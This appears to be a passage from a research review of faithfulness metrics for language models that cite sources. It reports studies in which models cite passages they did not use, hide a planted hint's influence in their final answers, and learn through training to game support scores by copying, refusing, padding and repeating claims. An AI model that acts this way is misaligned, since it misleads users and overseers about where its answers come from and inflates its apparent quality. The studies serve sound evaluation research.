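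Low scores are also hard to interpret. Removing a document might lower the probability of a word from 0.9 to 0.6, and the model would still choose that word. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for their full set of 7,405 questions because it needs about eleven runs per question, so they have no estimate of how often the documents a model cites differ from those that influenced its answer.

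### Replacing a fact

Replacing a fact in the passages avoids some of these problems by making the passages disagree with the model's memory. *Cited but Unused* finds a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It replaces that value with a false one in every passage and asks the question again. If the model gives the false value, it relied on the passages. If it gives the original value, the test counts the claim as coming from memory.

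On questions from the ASQA dataset, six open-weight models answered from 1.2% to 15.7% of claims from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 15.7%, nearly twice that of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B, so size was not the only factor. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they answered from memory, about as often as to other claims.

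Small details of the method changed these rates considerably. An early version left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could read the original value in a title and appear to remember it. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. The choice of false date also mattered:

| Distance of the false date from the original | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
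| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original answers and passages were the same in each row, so the differences reflect how the models responded to the edits. A model that relied on Passage A when it gave 1871 might answer from memory if the passage gave 1721. Wallat and colleagues anticipated this problem. The higher rates therefore probably overstate how often the models did not use the original passages, and the smallest edits should give the best estimates.

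Some models also detected the edits. In about a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's cases, the answer gave the false value but also included the original one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Smaller models almost never did this. More capable models may detect edits more often, which would make replacement tests harder to interpret.

*Cited but Unused* also reports that entailment classifiers could not identify which claims came from memory. When a classifier checked Qwen2.5-7B's claims against the passages they cited, its AUC was 0.53. This mostly shows that the classifier was poor. It was given edited passages, and none of the cited ones contained the value the model had recalled from memory, so a good classifier should have marked those claims as unsupported. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason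 to expect support checks to fail on the original passages, but it doesn't explain the failure on the edited ones.

#### The same question with and without the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, changed the context in a different way. In their benchmark, each question has two versions of its context, one that contains the answer and one that lacks a key piece of evidence. To make the incomplete version, they either replaced a supporting passage with an irrelevant one or had a language model rewrite the text, and two postgraduate students checked the rewrites. They instructed the model being tested to use only the context and to reply "I don't know" if the context wasn't enough.

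Across 3,344 pairs, 35 of the 39 models answered questions that lacked enough evidence substantially more often than they declined questions that had enough. In reasoning mode, Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of the questions that lacked enough evidence and declined only 2% of those that had it. Some of these answers were wrong guesses, but every model sometimes answered correctly without the evidence, which Zhang and colleagues call internal knowledge leakage.

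A model that answers correctly without the evidence didn't need the passage, but it might still have used the passage if it had been there. The most useful part of the benchmark for testing this is a set of 791 questions, each with a true context and a false one. Qwen3.6-27B gave the answer stated in the context 90% of the time when the context was true and 54% of the time when it was false. It declined to answer only 4% of the time with the false context. In most of the remaining cases it was probably answering from memory, but the scoring only records that its answer didn't match the context.

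The benchmark doesn't require citations, so it shows how much answers depend on the supplied text but not whether a model would cite that text honestly.

### Citing during writing and citing afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes or after the draft is finished. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added by a separate search to be unfaithful by design, because the search looks for passages that support the answer without knowing how the model reached it. The search could still find a passage the model had used, but only by coincidence. Citing during writing makes faithful citations possible but doesn't guarantee them. Command R+ cites this way, and it still cited Nixon's address.

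*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared citing sources during writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two librarians with experience of checking AI citations rated 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. On average, the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of responses when the system added citations afterwards and 69% when it cited during writing. Citations that were invented or outside the reference set appeared in 37% of responses when citations were added afterwards and 41% when they were added during writing.

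The automatic scores give a less clear result. Saxena and colleagues tested several methods, but the fairest comparison is between the two basic ones that use retrieval:

| Dataset | Coverage, during | Coverage, afterwards | Correctness, during | Correctness, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 34% | 62% | 32% | 34% |
| LongBench-Cite | 58% | 78% | 17% | 9% |
| REASONS | 80% | 81% | 28% | 27% |
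| FEVER | 70% | 75% | 77% | 67% |

Correctness here is an F1 score that compares citations with a fixed list. Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets but lower correctness on three. It is unclear exactly what coverage measures, because the paper defines it in almost the same words as citation recall, yet citing afterwards on ALCE had 62% coverage and 28% recall.

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses, and citing during writing only when precision matters most. That may be reasonable if the goal is to help readers check claims, but they did not measure whether the model used its sources. The human ratings favor adding citations afterwards, even though those citations don't show where the answer came from.

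Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Gao and colleagues' citation recall formula gives a claim with no cited passage a score of zero, so a model that followed this advice would score lower than one that answered from memory and cited a passage that happened to agree.

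## Does support for the answer vouch for the reasoning before it?

Citations and the reasoning trace are both records of how a model reached its answer. A support score doesn't assess the trace, so a model could misread a passage, contradict itself and still get a perfect score if its final answer happened to match what it cited.

### Three links in a search agent's work

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) divide a search agent's loop of thinking and searching into three links and test each separately. Their framework, VERITAS, also uses some of the tests as training rewards.

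| Link | The link holds if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought identified or implied | ALCE's entailment classifier, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
| Information to thought | The next thought is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from what the search just returned | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
| Thought to answer | The last thought before the answer entails the answer | ALCE's entailment classifier, or a check that the answer's words appear in that thought |

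Zhou and colleagues ran these tests on versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch, which Khan and Bhuyan also studied, and on another search agent, DeSA. All three had learned from rewards for correct final answers. The table gives results for the versions with 7 billion parameters. The results for queries and thoughts come from Claude's verdicts, and those for answers come from the word check. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

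| Dataset | Agent | Accuracy | Thought to query | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search-R1 | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Natural Questions | ReSearch | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| Natural Questions | DeSA | 46.8% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 57.5% |
| HotpotQA | Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| HotpotQA | ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
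| HotpotQA | DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its steps follow from one another. On Natural Questions, DeSA was 7 points more accurate than ReSearch, but its information-to-thought score was 45 points lower. Zhou and colleagues conclude that all the agents' queries follow well from their thoughts. That fits the results for Search-R1 and ReSearch, but not DeSA's score of 25.6% for this link on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents.

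A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting had an even larger gap. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 48.8%, slightly above the original's, but its information-to-thought score was 24.1% and its thought-to-answer score only 3.2%. After a search, this version often wrote its next query without discussing the results. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. Its last thought before answering might be only, for example, that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

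Almost half of those answers were correct, so the model was getting them from the passages or from memory without writing down how. A low score shows that the trace leaves out a connection, but not that the model ignored the evidence.

The scores also depend on the test. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the word check passed 80.8% of answers and the entailment classifier passed 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues prefer the word check because the classifier often rejects sound pairs when the answer is only a name or a short phrase. But for a smaller version of DeSA, the word check passed 45.2% and the classifier passed 72.6%, so switching tests would reverse the order of the two agents.

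### Circular support

The thought-to-answer test has a more basic problem. Suppose a trace consists of lines $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the last line states the answer $a$. The last line then entails the answer, and adding premises never cancels an entailment, so

$$s_n \models a \quad \Rightarrow \quad \{s_1, \dots, s_n\} \models a$$

whatever the earlier lines contain. They could be irrelevant, false or missing, and the trace would still support the answer. This is circular support, because the evidence for the answer is the same answer written a moment earlier.

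Suppose an agent working on the lighthouse question writes this trace:

1. Passage C mentions a radio beacon.
2. Beacons cost less than lighthouse keepers.
3. So the harbour board closed the lighthouse to save money.

If the agent then answers that the board closed the lighthouse to save money, line 3 fully supports the answer, but Passage C does not. The word check is even weaker, because if the last thought were "The reason was either money or a lack of ships", either answer would pass.

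Support is circular only when an evaluator counts the model's own reasoning as evidence. Checking the answer against the cited passages avoids this, because the model didn't write those passages.

### How much the final line matters

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, October 2026) reports experiments that edited models' stored traces and had the models answer from the edited versions. One experiment separated the final line from the rest of the trace. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, answered 2,000 questions from each of two datasets whose questions require combining facts. The models had the full set of passages every time, and only the trace changed.

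| Trace supplied | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 48.0% | 53.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Final line only | 46.0% | 52.2% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Everything except the final line | 42.1% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 32.2% |
| No trace | 41.8% | 43.7% | 18.2% | 25.6% |
| Trace from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The final line alone gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole trace. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, the trace without its final line barely improved accuracy over no trace. For Qwen3-14B, it gave 6.5 of the 9.4 points that the whole trace added, perhaps because an earlier line sometimes names the answer. With a trace from another question, accuracy fell sharply even though the right passages were in the prompt.

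Editing the conclusion also caused far more errors than removing a step. When Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, 40% to 64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and dataset. When they deleted the step most similar to a supporting sentence in the passages, only 5% to 16% became wrong.

The earlier steps may still have shaped the final line, because the model wrote them first. The experiment starts from a finished trace, so it tests only how the model gets from the trace to the answer. The passages the model reads while reasoning do affect its accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% on MuSiQue with all the passages. Removing the irrelevant ones just before it answered raised accuracy to 39.5%, and removing them before it wrote the trace raised it to 47.0%.

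### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Li and colleagues then made the trace contradict the passages. They replaced the answer throughout a question's supporting passages with a false one of the same type, such as a different birthplace for the television host Jimmy Fallon. Each model wrote one trace from the original passages and another from the edited ones. The researchers kept the pairs in which each trace stated the answer from its own passages, then swapped the passages between the two traces before the model answered.

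They compared two ways of asking for the answer. In continuation, the trace sits in the model's own thinking block, after the passages, and the model carries on from there. In a separate call, a new request supplies the trace as ordinary text, with the passages after it. On HotpotQA, the answers divided as follows, with the rest matching both sources or neither:

| Model | Continuation: follows trace | Continuation: follows passages | Separate call: follows trace | Separate call: follows passages |
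|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.4% | 24.0% | 15.9% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 77.6% | 13.6% | 19.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 14.1% | 34.0% | 60.1% |

Li and colleagues did not calculate support scores, but in continuation, most answers agreed with the trace and contradicted the passages given to the model. A test of whether the trace supports the answer would therefore pass these answers, even though they would fail a comparison with the passages.

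Some of this could come from the model's memory, since the outdated trace sometimes gave the true answer. But when the trace gave the false answer and the passages gave the true one, Qwen3-14B still followed the trace 69.0% of the time in continuation.

Removing the trace to test whether the model used it, as one might remove a passage, would not have revealed the difference between the two setups. When the trace and passages agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points in both setups. Yet the model deferred to the trace much more in the continuation setup.

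When Qwen3-14B continued from an earlier trace, telling it to check the trace against the evidence did not help, and it still followed the trace 73.6% of the time. When Li and colleagues had it reason again from the current passages and presented the old trace as notes that might be wrong, it followed the passages 86.6% of the time. A model told to verify its reasoning may therefore not reconsider it.

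Putting the trace after the passages in the separate call accounted for most of the gap between the setups for Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, but less of it for gpt-oss-20b. The conflicts were also artificial, and every trace contained an explicit conclusion. In ordinary use, where the trace and the passages usually agree, the same deference would do no harm and go unnoticed.

### Checking every step

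An evaluator can avoid circular support by checking each step of the trace against the documents. *GRACE* does this for traces from ten models. In *GRACE*, a step is context-faithful if the documents support every claim it introduces, or if those claims follow validly from the documents. This measures the source faithfulness of each step, not process faithfulness.

In the lighthouse trace, line 1 would pass. Line 2 would fail because no passage compares costs, and line 3 would fail because it depends on line 2.

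*GRACE* used three language models to label the steps of about 160,000 traces. Its test set contains 437 traces on which the models disagreed, and pairs of trained annotators labelled all 2,044 steps in these traces. The annotators agreed well on which steps were faithful, with a kappa of 0.82.

A correct answer is weak evidence that every step before it was sound. Among the test traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This percentage may not hold for ordinary traces, because the developers deliberately chose difficult ones. The models also may not have reached those answers through the unfaithful steps, because a mistaken aside gets the same label as a false premise that the conclusion depends on.

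The types of error differed between tasks. In the two datasets that involve linking facts across Wikipedia passages, 46.2% of the errors were claims the documents didn't support. Other steps contradicted a document, attached a fact to the wrong person or thing, or overlooked evidence. In the other two datasets, which come from reasoning exams, the most common errors were drawing too strong a conclusion and misreading the argument, at 34.4% each.

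Finding these errors automatically is still difficult, at least on the test set's hard cases. The best judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 81.5 for labelling steps as faithful or unfaithful and 72.1 for naming the type of error. Without a list of possible error types, Gemma-4-31B's F1 for labelling steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8. A step-level score therefore depends on the judge's instructions, as an answer-level score does.

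### Supported statements with a missing link

Even if every statement has support, the statements may not add up to an argument. Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, describe a model asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. Its explanation names the guitarist, Steve Stevens, and one of his albums, then moves on to Warner Bros. Records and its parent company, Warner Music Group. Most of the statements have support, but none connects Stevens to Warner Bros. Records.

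Their method, LogicScore, looks for such gaps in the written explanation that accompanies a short answer. A language model splits the explanation into separate statements. Starting from the correct answer, the program looks for statements that share a name with one another until it reaches something in the question. It then calculates three measures:

- *Completeness* is 1 if the program finds a path from the answer back to the question, and 0 if it doesn't.
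- *Essentiality* is the share of statements on that path, or 0 if there is no path.
- *Determinateness* is 1 if another model, given only the question and the explanation, arrives at the same short answer, and 0 if it doesn't.

The paper's introduction contrasts Gemini 3 Pro's citation precision of 92.85% with its Essentiality of 35.11%. Essentiality is zero whenever the program finds no path, so the average reflects broken explanations as well as unnecessary steps. The 35.11% figure therefore doesn't mean that only about a third of the model's reasoning steps were necessary.

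The two can be separated. Because explanations without a path contribute nothing to the average, dividing average Essentiality by average Completeness gives the average share of statements on the path among explanations that have one. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are:

| Dataset | Completeness | Essentiality | Share on the path, where one exists | Determinateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 78.7% | 39.7% | 50% | 98.6% |
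| MuSiQue | 59.2% | 39.0% | 66% | 94.1% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 85.8% | 53.9% | 63% | 94.7% |

In complete explanations, between half and two thirds of the statements were on the path. Some of the others may have given useful background rather than padding. All three Essentiality figures in the table are above the 35.11% in the introduction, so it cannot be their average. The contrast with citation precision holds whichever figures are used, but the ones in the results are better to cite.

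The gap between Completeness and Determinateness is more relevant to circular support. On MuSiQue, another model could recover Gemini 3 Pro's answer from 94.1% of its explanations (Determinateness), but only 59.2% contained a path to the correct answer (Completeness). An explanation that simply states its conclusion makes the answer easy to recover, whether or not the steps lead there. Wrong answers also account for part of the gap, because Completeness is scored against the correct answer and Determinateness against the model's own. A wrong answer can therefore lower Completeness without affecting Determinateness.

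LogicScore can also accept a connection between two statements because they mention the same person, even though neither follows from the other, and it may miss a valid connection if the model that extracts the statements makes a mistake. On 100 sampled answers, Yan and colleagues found that its scores agreed with human ratings more closely than did the scores of a language model asked to judge the explanations directly.

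### Planting a hint

VERITAS, GRACE and LogicScore all compare one piece of text with another. A trace could pass every such comparison and still leave out what determined the answer.

Suppose Passage A dates the lighthouse to 1871 and a fourth passage dates it to 1873. A user mentions that 1873 sounds right, and the model chooses 1873 because of that remark. Its trace quotes both passages accurately but attributes the choice to the fourth passage's greater detail. The fourth passage supports the answer and the steps connect, but the trace omits the user's remark, which was the real reason for the choice.

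Researchers test for this by planting a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check the trace for any acknowledgment that the model used it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including suggested answers and clues in metadata. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases.

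In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, 53.9% of the time, and consistency hints 35.5% of the time. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

These rates depend on who or what judges the traces. Young cites a companion study in which three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The methods probably disagree partly because a trace can mention a hint without admitting that it affected the answer. The 50-point difference between the models with the highest and lowest rates is too large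 to attribute easily to the choice of judge, but smaller differences between models may depend on it.

Which text the evaluator reads matters even more. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking text. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

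Hint tests provide evidence about process faithfulness that text comparisons can't, because the researcher knows that the hint changed the answer. But they test only the influence of the planted hint. A trace that acknowledges following the hint may still misstate why the model followed it or how the model ruled out the other answers, so an acknowledgment rate of 89.9% does not mean that 89.9% of the traces were faithful.

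## How can the wording of an answer raise the score?

A model can raise its support score by changing how it writes, without getting better at using its sources. It can copy sentences from them, write less, make claims too obvious to fail a support check, or repeat its easiest claims and split them into several. None of these is necessarily a fault in a single answer. But when people use the score to train a model or to compare systems that write differently, they cause inflation, a rise in the score without a matching rise in faithfulness.

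### Copying

"The granite tower is 31 metres tall" is a sentence from Passage A, so a judge that checks it against Passage A will almost certainly pass it. Copying the sentence avoids the risk that the model makes a mistake when describing the tower in its own words, or that the judge fails to recognise a correct paraphrase.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much this matters. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise. A copied sentence can still make an unsupported claim. In "The harbour board closed the Carrow Point lighthouse in 1968 to save money", 10 of the 13 words are copied from Passage C, but the model invented the motive.

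Their support score is the share of an answer's sentences that the supplied passages support. The answers contain no citations, so any passage counts. Let $r$ be the share of sentences that the model copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences with support, and $s_a$ the same share for authored sentences. Then

$$\text{score} = r\,s_c + (1-r)\,s_a = s_a + r\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Copying therefore raises the score whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones. In RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts, 12.2% of authored sentences contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones, so $s_a = 87.8\%$ and $s_c = 98.1\%$. A model that copies a fifth of its sentences would score 89.9%, and one that copies four fifths would score 96.0%, although their authored sentences are equally reliable.

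The formula is exact, but this example assumes that the two rates stay fixed as copying increases, which may not be true. A model that copied only where it was least sure of its own wording would also raise $s_a$, because copying would replace its riskiest sentences. When Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, the ones that copied more tended to score higher, for every model and dataset they tried. Picking the best-scoring answer of the eight increased copying before any training.

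### Training a model to maximise the score

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, using the support score as its reward. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a question, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. Training makes every word of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every word of an answer with a negative one less likely.

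The table gives results on ASQA, whose questions can have several correct short answers. Exact match is the share of those short answers that appear in the model's answer. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that the question alone would also support.

| Training | Support score | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
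| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with plain GRPO made the support score almost perfect but the answers much worse. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. These answers also violated the prompt's instruction to answer "in your own words", but the reward didn't depend on following it.

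The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 87.3% to 99.8%, but in a different way. The share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, which would have looked like an improvement to a researcher who checked only for copying. However, the model's most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%.

#### Why the penalties didn't help

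A KL penalty lowers the reward when the model's output drifts from what the original model would have written. The penalty kept Qwen's copying at about the original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. The two Qwen models trained with this penalty declined to answer between 44% and 76% of the questions in ELI5 and ExpertQA, two question sets that the models had not trained on.

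Pham and colleagues argue that changing the strength of the penalty, $\beta$, wouldn't remove the problem. In theory, the best policy under the penalty gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Any answer with a higher score gains probability at every value of $\beta$, whatever the reason for the higher score. A larger $\beta$ reduces the inflation, but it reduces the genuine improvement too. The argument is sound as far as it goes, though they tried only one non-zero strength, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly each of the two shrinks.

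The copy penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the share of copied words, set just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. The model stopped copying and started declining to answer. It still averaged 92.0% while declining 64.5% of the questions, so the refusals must have averaged at least 88%. The checker apparently accepted sentences like "The provided passages do not contain the answer" as supported, though they were often false. Across all the models and datasets, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

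### Writing less and refusing

Deleting claims 4 and 5 from the lighthouse answer would raise its score from 0.60 to 1.00. Removing the museum claim might improve the answer, but the answer would also no longer mention that the lighthouse had closed. A higher score can therefore result from careful editing or from leaving out half of what the user asked.

How much a model gains by writing less depends on the scoring rule. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. If the score is the share of claims that are supported, its expected value is 95% whether the answer has one claim or ten, so writing less helps only if the model drops the claims least likely to be supported. If a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 60% of the time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether long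 answers stay within a supplied document, uses a rule like this and warns that short, evasive answers can score well under it. In one of its examples, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the answer says that it is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too". The document supports all of this, but the user learns almost nothing. The benchmark therefore counts an answer as inaccurate if judges find that it doesn't sufficiently address the request.

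In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that answers lost detail during training. They scored answers by factual precision, the share of claims that a web search supports. This is calculated the same way as answer-claim support, except that the evaluator finds the evidence. They had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

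A small change to the formula can lower the scores of very short answers. For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues used $F/(T+1)$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total. They added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but as a result, when every claim is supported, a one-claim answer scores 0.50 and a fifty-claim answer 0.98. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this rewards longer answers at the same precision. That may be why the number of supported claims rose to 30.0 in a run with no other reward for detail.

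Refusing is the extreme case of writing less. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) calls this "faithfulness masking", because a model that refuses every question makes no unsupported claims and gets a perfect score. When a metric leaves refusals out of the average, a model can also score well by declining hard questions. Amatya and colleagues found this with an accuracy score when they tested a published model from KnowRL, a training method that gives credit for declining. The model's score on SimpleQA rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but it declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded those.

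A model should refuse to answer when the sources don't contain the answer, so a score shouldn't penalise every refusal. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives a model zero for refusing an answerable question and separately measures how often it correctly refuses unanswerable ones. This requires knowing in advance which questions the sources can answer.

### Obvious and off-topic claims

Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. Someone who asks why the Carrow Point lighthouse closed already knows that it closed, so "The Carrow Point lighthouse has closed" is vacuous. Adding five sentences like this would raise the lighthouse answer's score from three out of five to eight out of ten.

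People often restate a question before answering it, so some vacuous sentences are normal. More than a fifth of Qwen's supported authored sentences on ASQA were vacuous before training. But vacuous sentences count as much as the sentences that answer the question. Padding is even easier under rewards that exempt uncited sentences, such as the one Zhu and colleagues adapted from *DR Tulu*, although their results don't show that their agent learned to pad its answers.

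A claim can also need evidence, have it, and still be irrelevant. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their later comparison of rewards suggests that this was a general tendency. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model:

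| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision gave the highest scores for both but the worst answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Quality recovered when the model was rewarded for answers that another model preferred to the original model's, and precision was less than two points lower than with the reward for precision alone.

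Amatya and colleagues reproduced this method with about a tenth of the training and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the resulting biographies. They also reproduced four other factuality training methods. For every method that produced long answers, leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. However, the VeriScore paper, which introduced a later factuality metric, had argued against an earlier relevance filter because it also removed many claims worth checking.

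### Repeating and splitting easy claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, describe an even simpler trick. A biography of Joe Biden that says "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect factual precision. They tested this with FActScore, which splits a biography into small claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. They fine-tuned two versions each of Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. One version of each was trained to write biographies full of obvious facts, and the other to repeat easy facts in different words and list alternatives for facts it was unsure of.

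| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher when it stated the obvious than Mistral-7B did when it wrote normally. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough of these additions, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

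These models were trained to exploit the metric, so the table shows what is possible, not what usually happens. But Llama-3.1-8B produced "A song was released." without being shown examples, which suggests that ordinary training can lead to answers like this when the score is the only reward.

The last column of the table uses their repair, Core, which selects claims before the judge sees them. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". Each claim $c$ gets a weight

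$$w(c) = \min_h \left(-\log p(c \mid h)\right)$$

where $h$ ranges over the statements on the list. A claim that follows from one of them has a weight near zero, while a surprising claim has a high weight. Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set entails another. This removes repetitions, and claims that the list makes obvious don't count.

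The same rule deals with a model that hedges by listing alternatives. Suppose the model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed heads and tails. If the sentence is split into two claims, one is true and the score is 50%. Core keeps the unsplit claim because it is far less probable than either half alone and so carries more weight. That claim is false, so the score is zero.

Core depends on the models that estimate these probabilities and entailments, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it prevents every way of inflating the score. An irrelevant list of facts about immigration law, for example, would be both surprising and free of repetition, so they add a relevance check that gives zero weight to claims from irrelevant sentences.

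#### Moving the sentence breaks

Moving the sentence breaks can raise the score even if the judge requires full support. In the lighthouse answer, a model could split claim 3 into three sentences: the lighthouse had an oil lamp, it got an electric one, and the change came in 1902. It could then join the unsupported claims 4 and 5 into one sentence. The answer would give the same information, but five of its six sentences would pass, and its score would rise from 0.60 to 0.83.

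Splitting every sentence into small claims removes most of this advantage, because it separates the claims that were joined. But the score still depends on the splitting method, and *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that a method that gives higher scores doesn't necessarily split the text better. The safest way to compare two systems is therefore to use the same extractor for both and remove duplicate claims before counting.

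### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a change to training that addresses both copied and vacuous sentences. They think part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two good authored sentences and an unsupported one. The first scores 1 and the second 2/3. Training then makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the second answer less likely. Using answers from untrained models, they calculated that GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 75.5% of the supported, authored, non-vacuous sentences.

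Their method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores and compares sentences instead of answers:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. Any copied sentence gets a credit of zero.
3. The checker reads each remaining sentence with only the question as evidence. If it accepts the sentence, the credit is zero.
4. The checker reads the rest with the passages and gives a probability $p$ that they support the sentence. The credit is
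$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$
which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ or below, about 0.85 at $p = 0.9$, and 1 at $p = 1$.
5. Each sentence's advantage is its credit minus the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers, divided by their standard deviation. Every word in the sentence gets this advantage.

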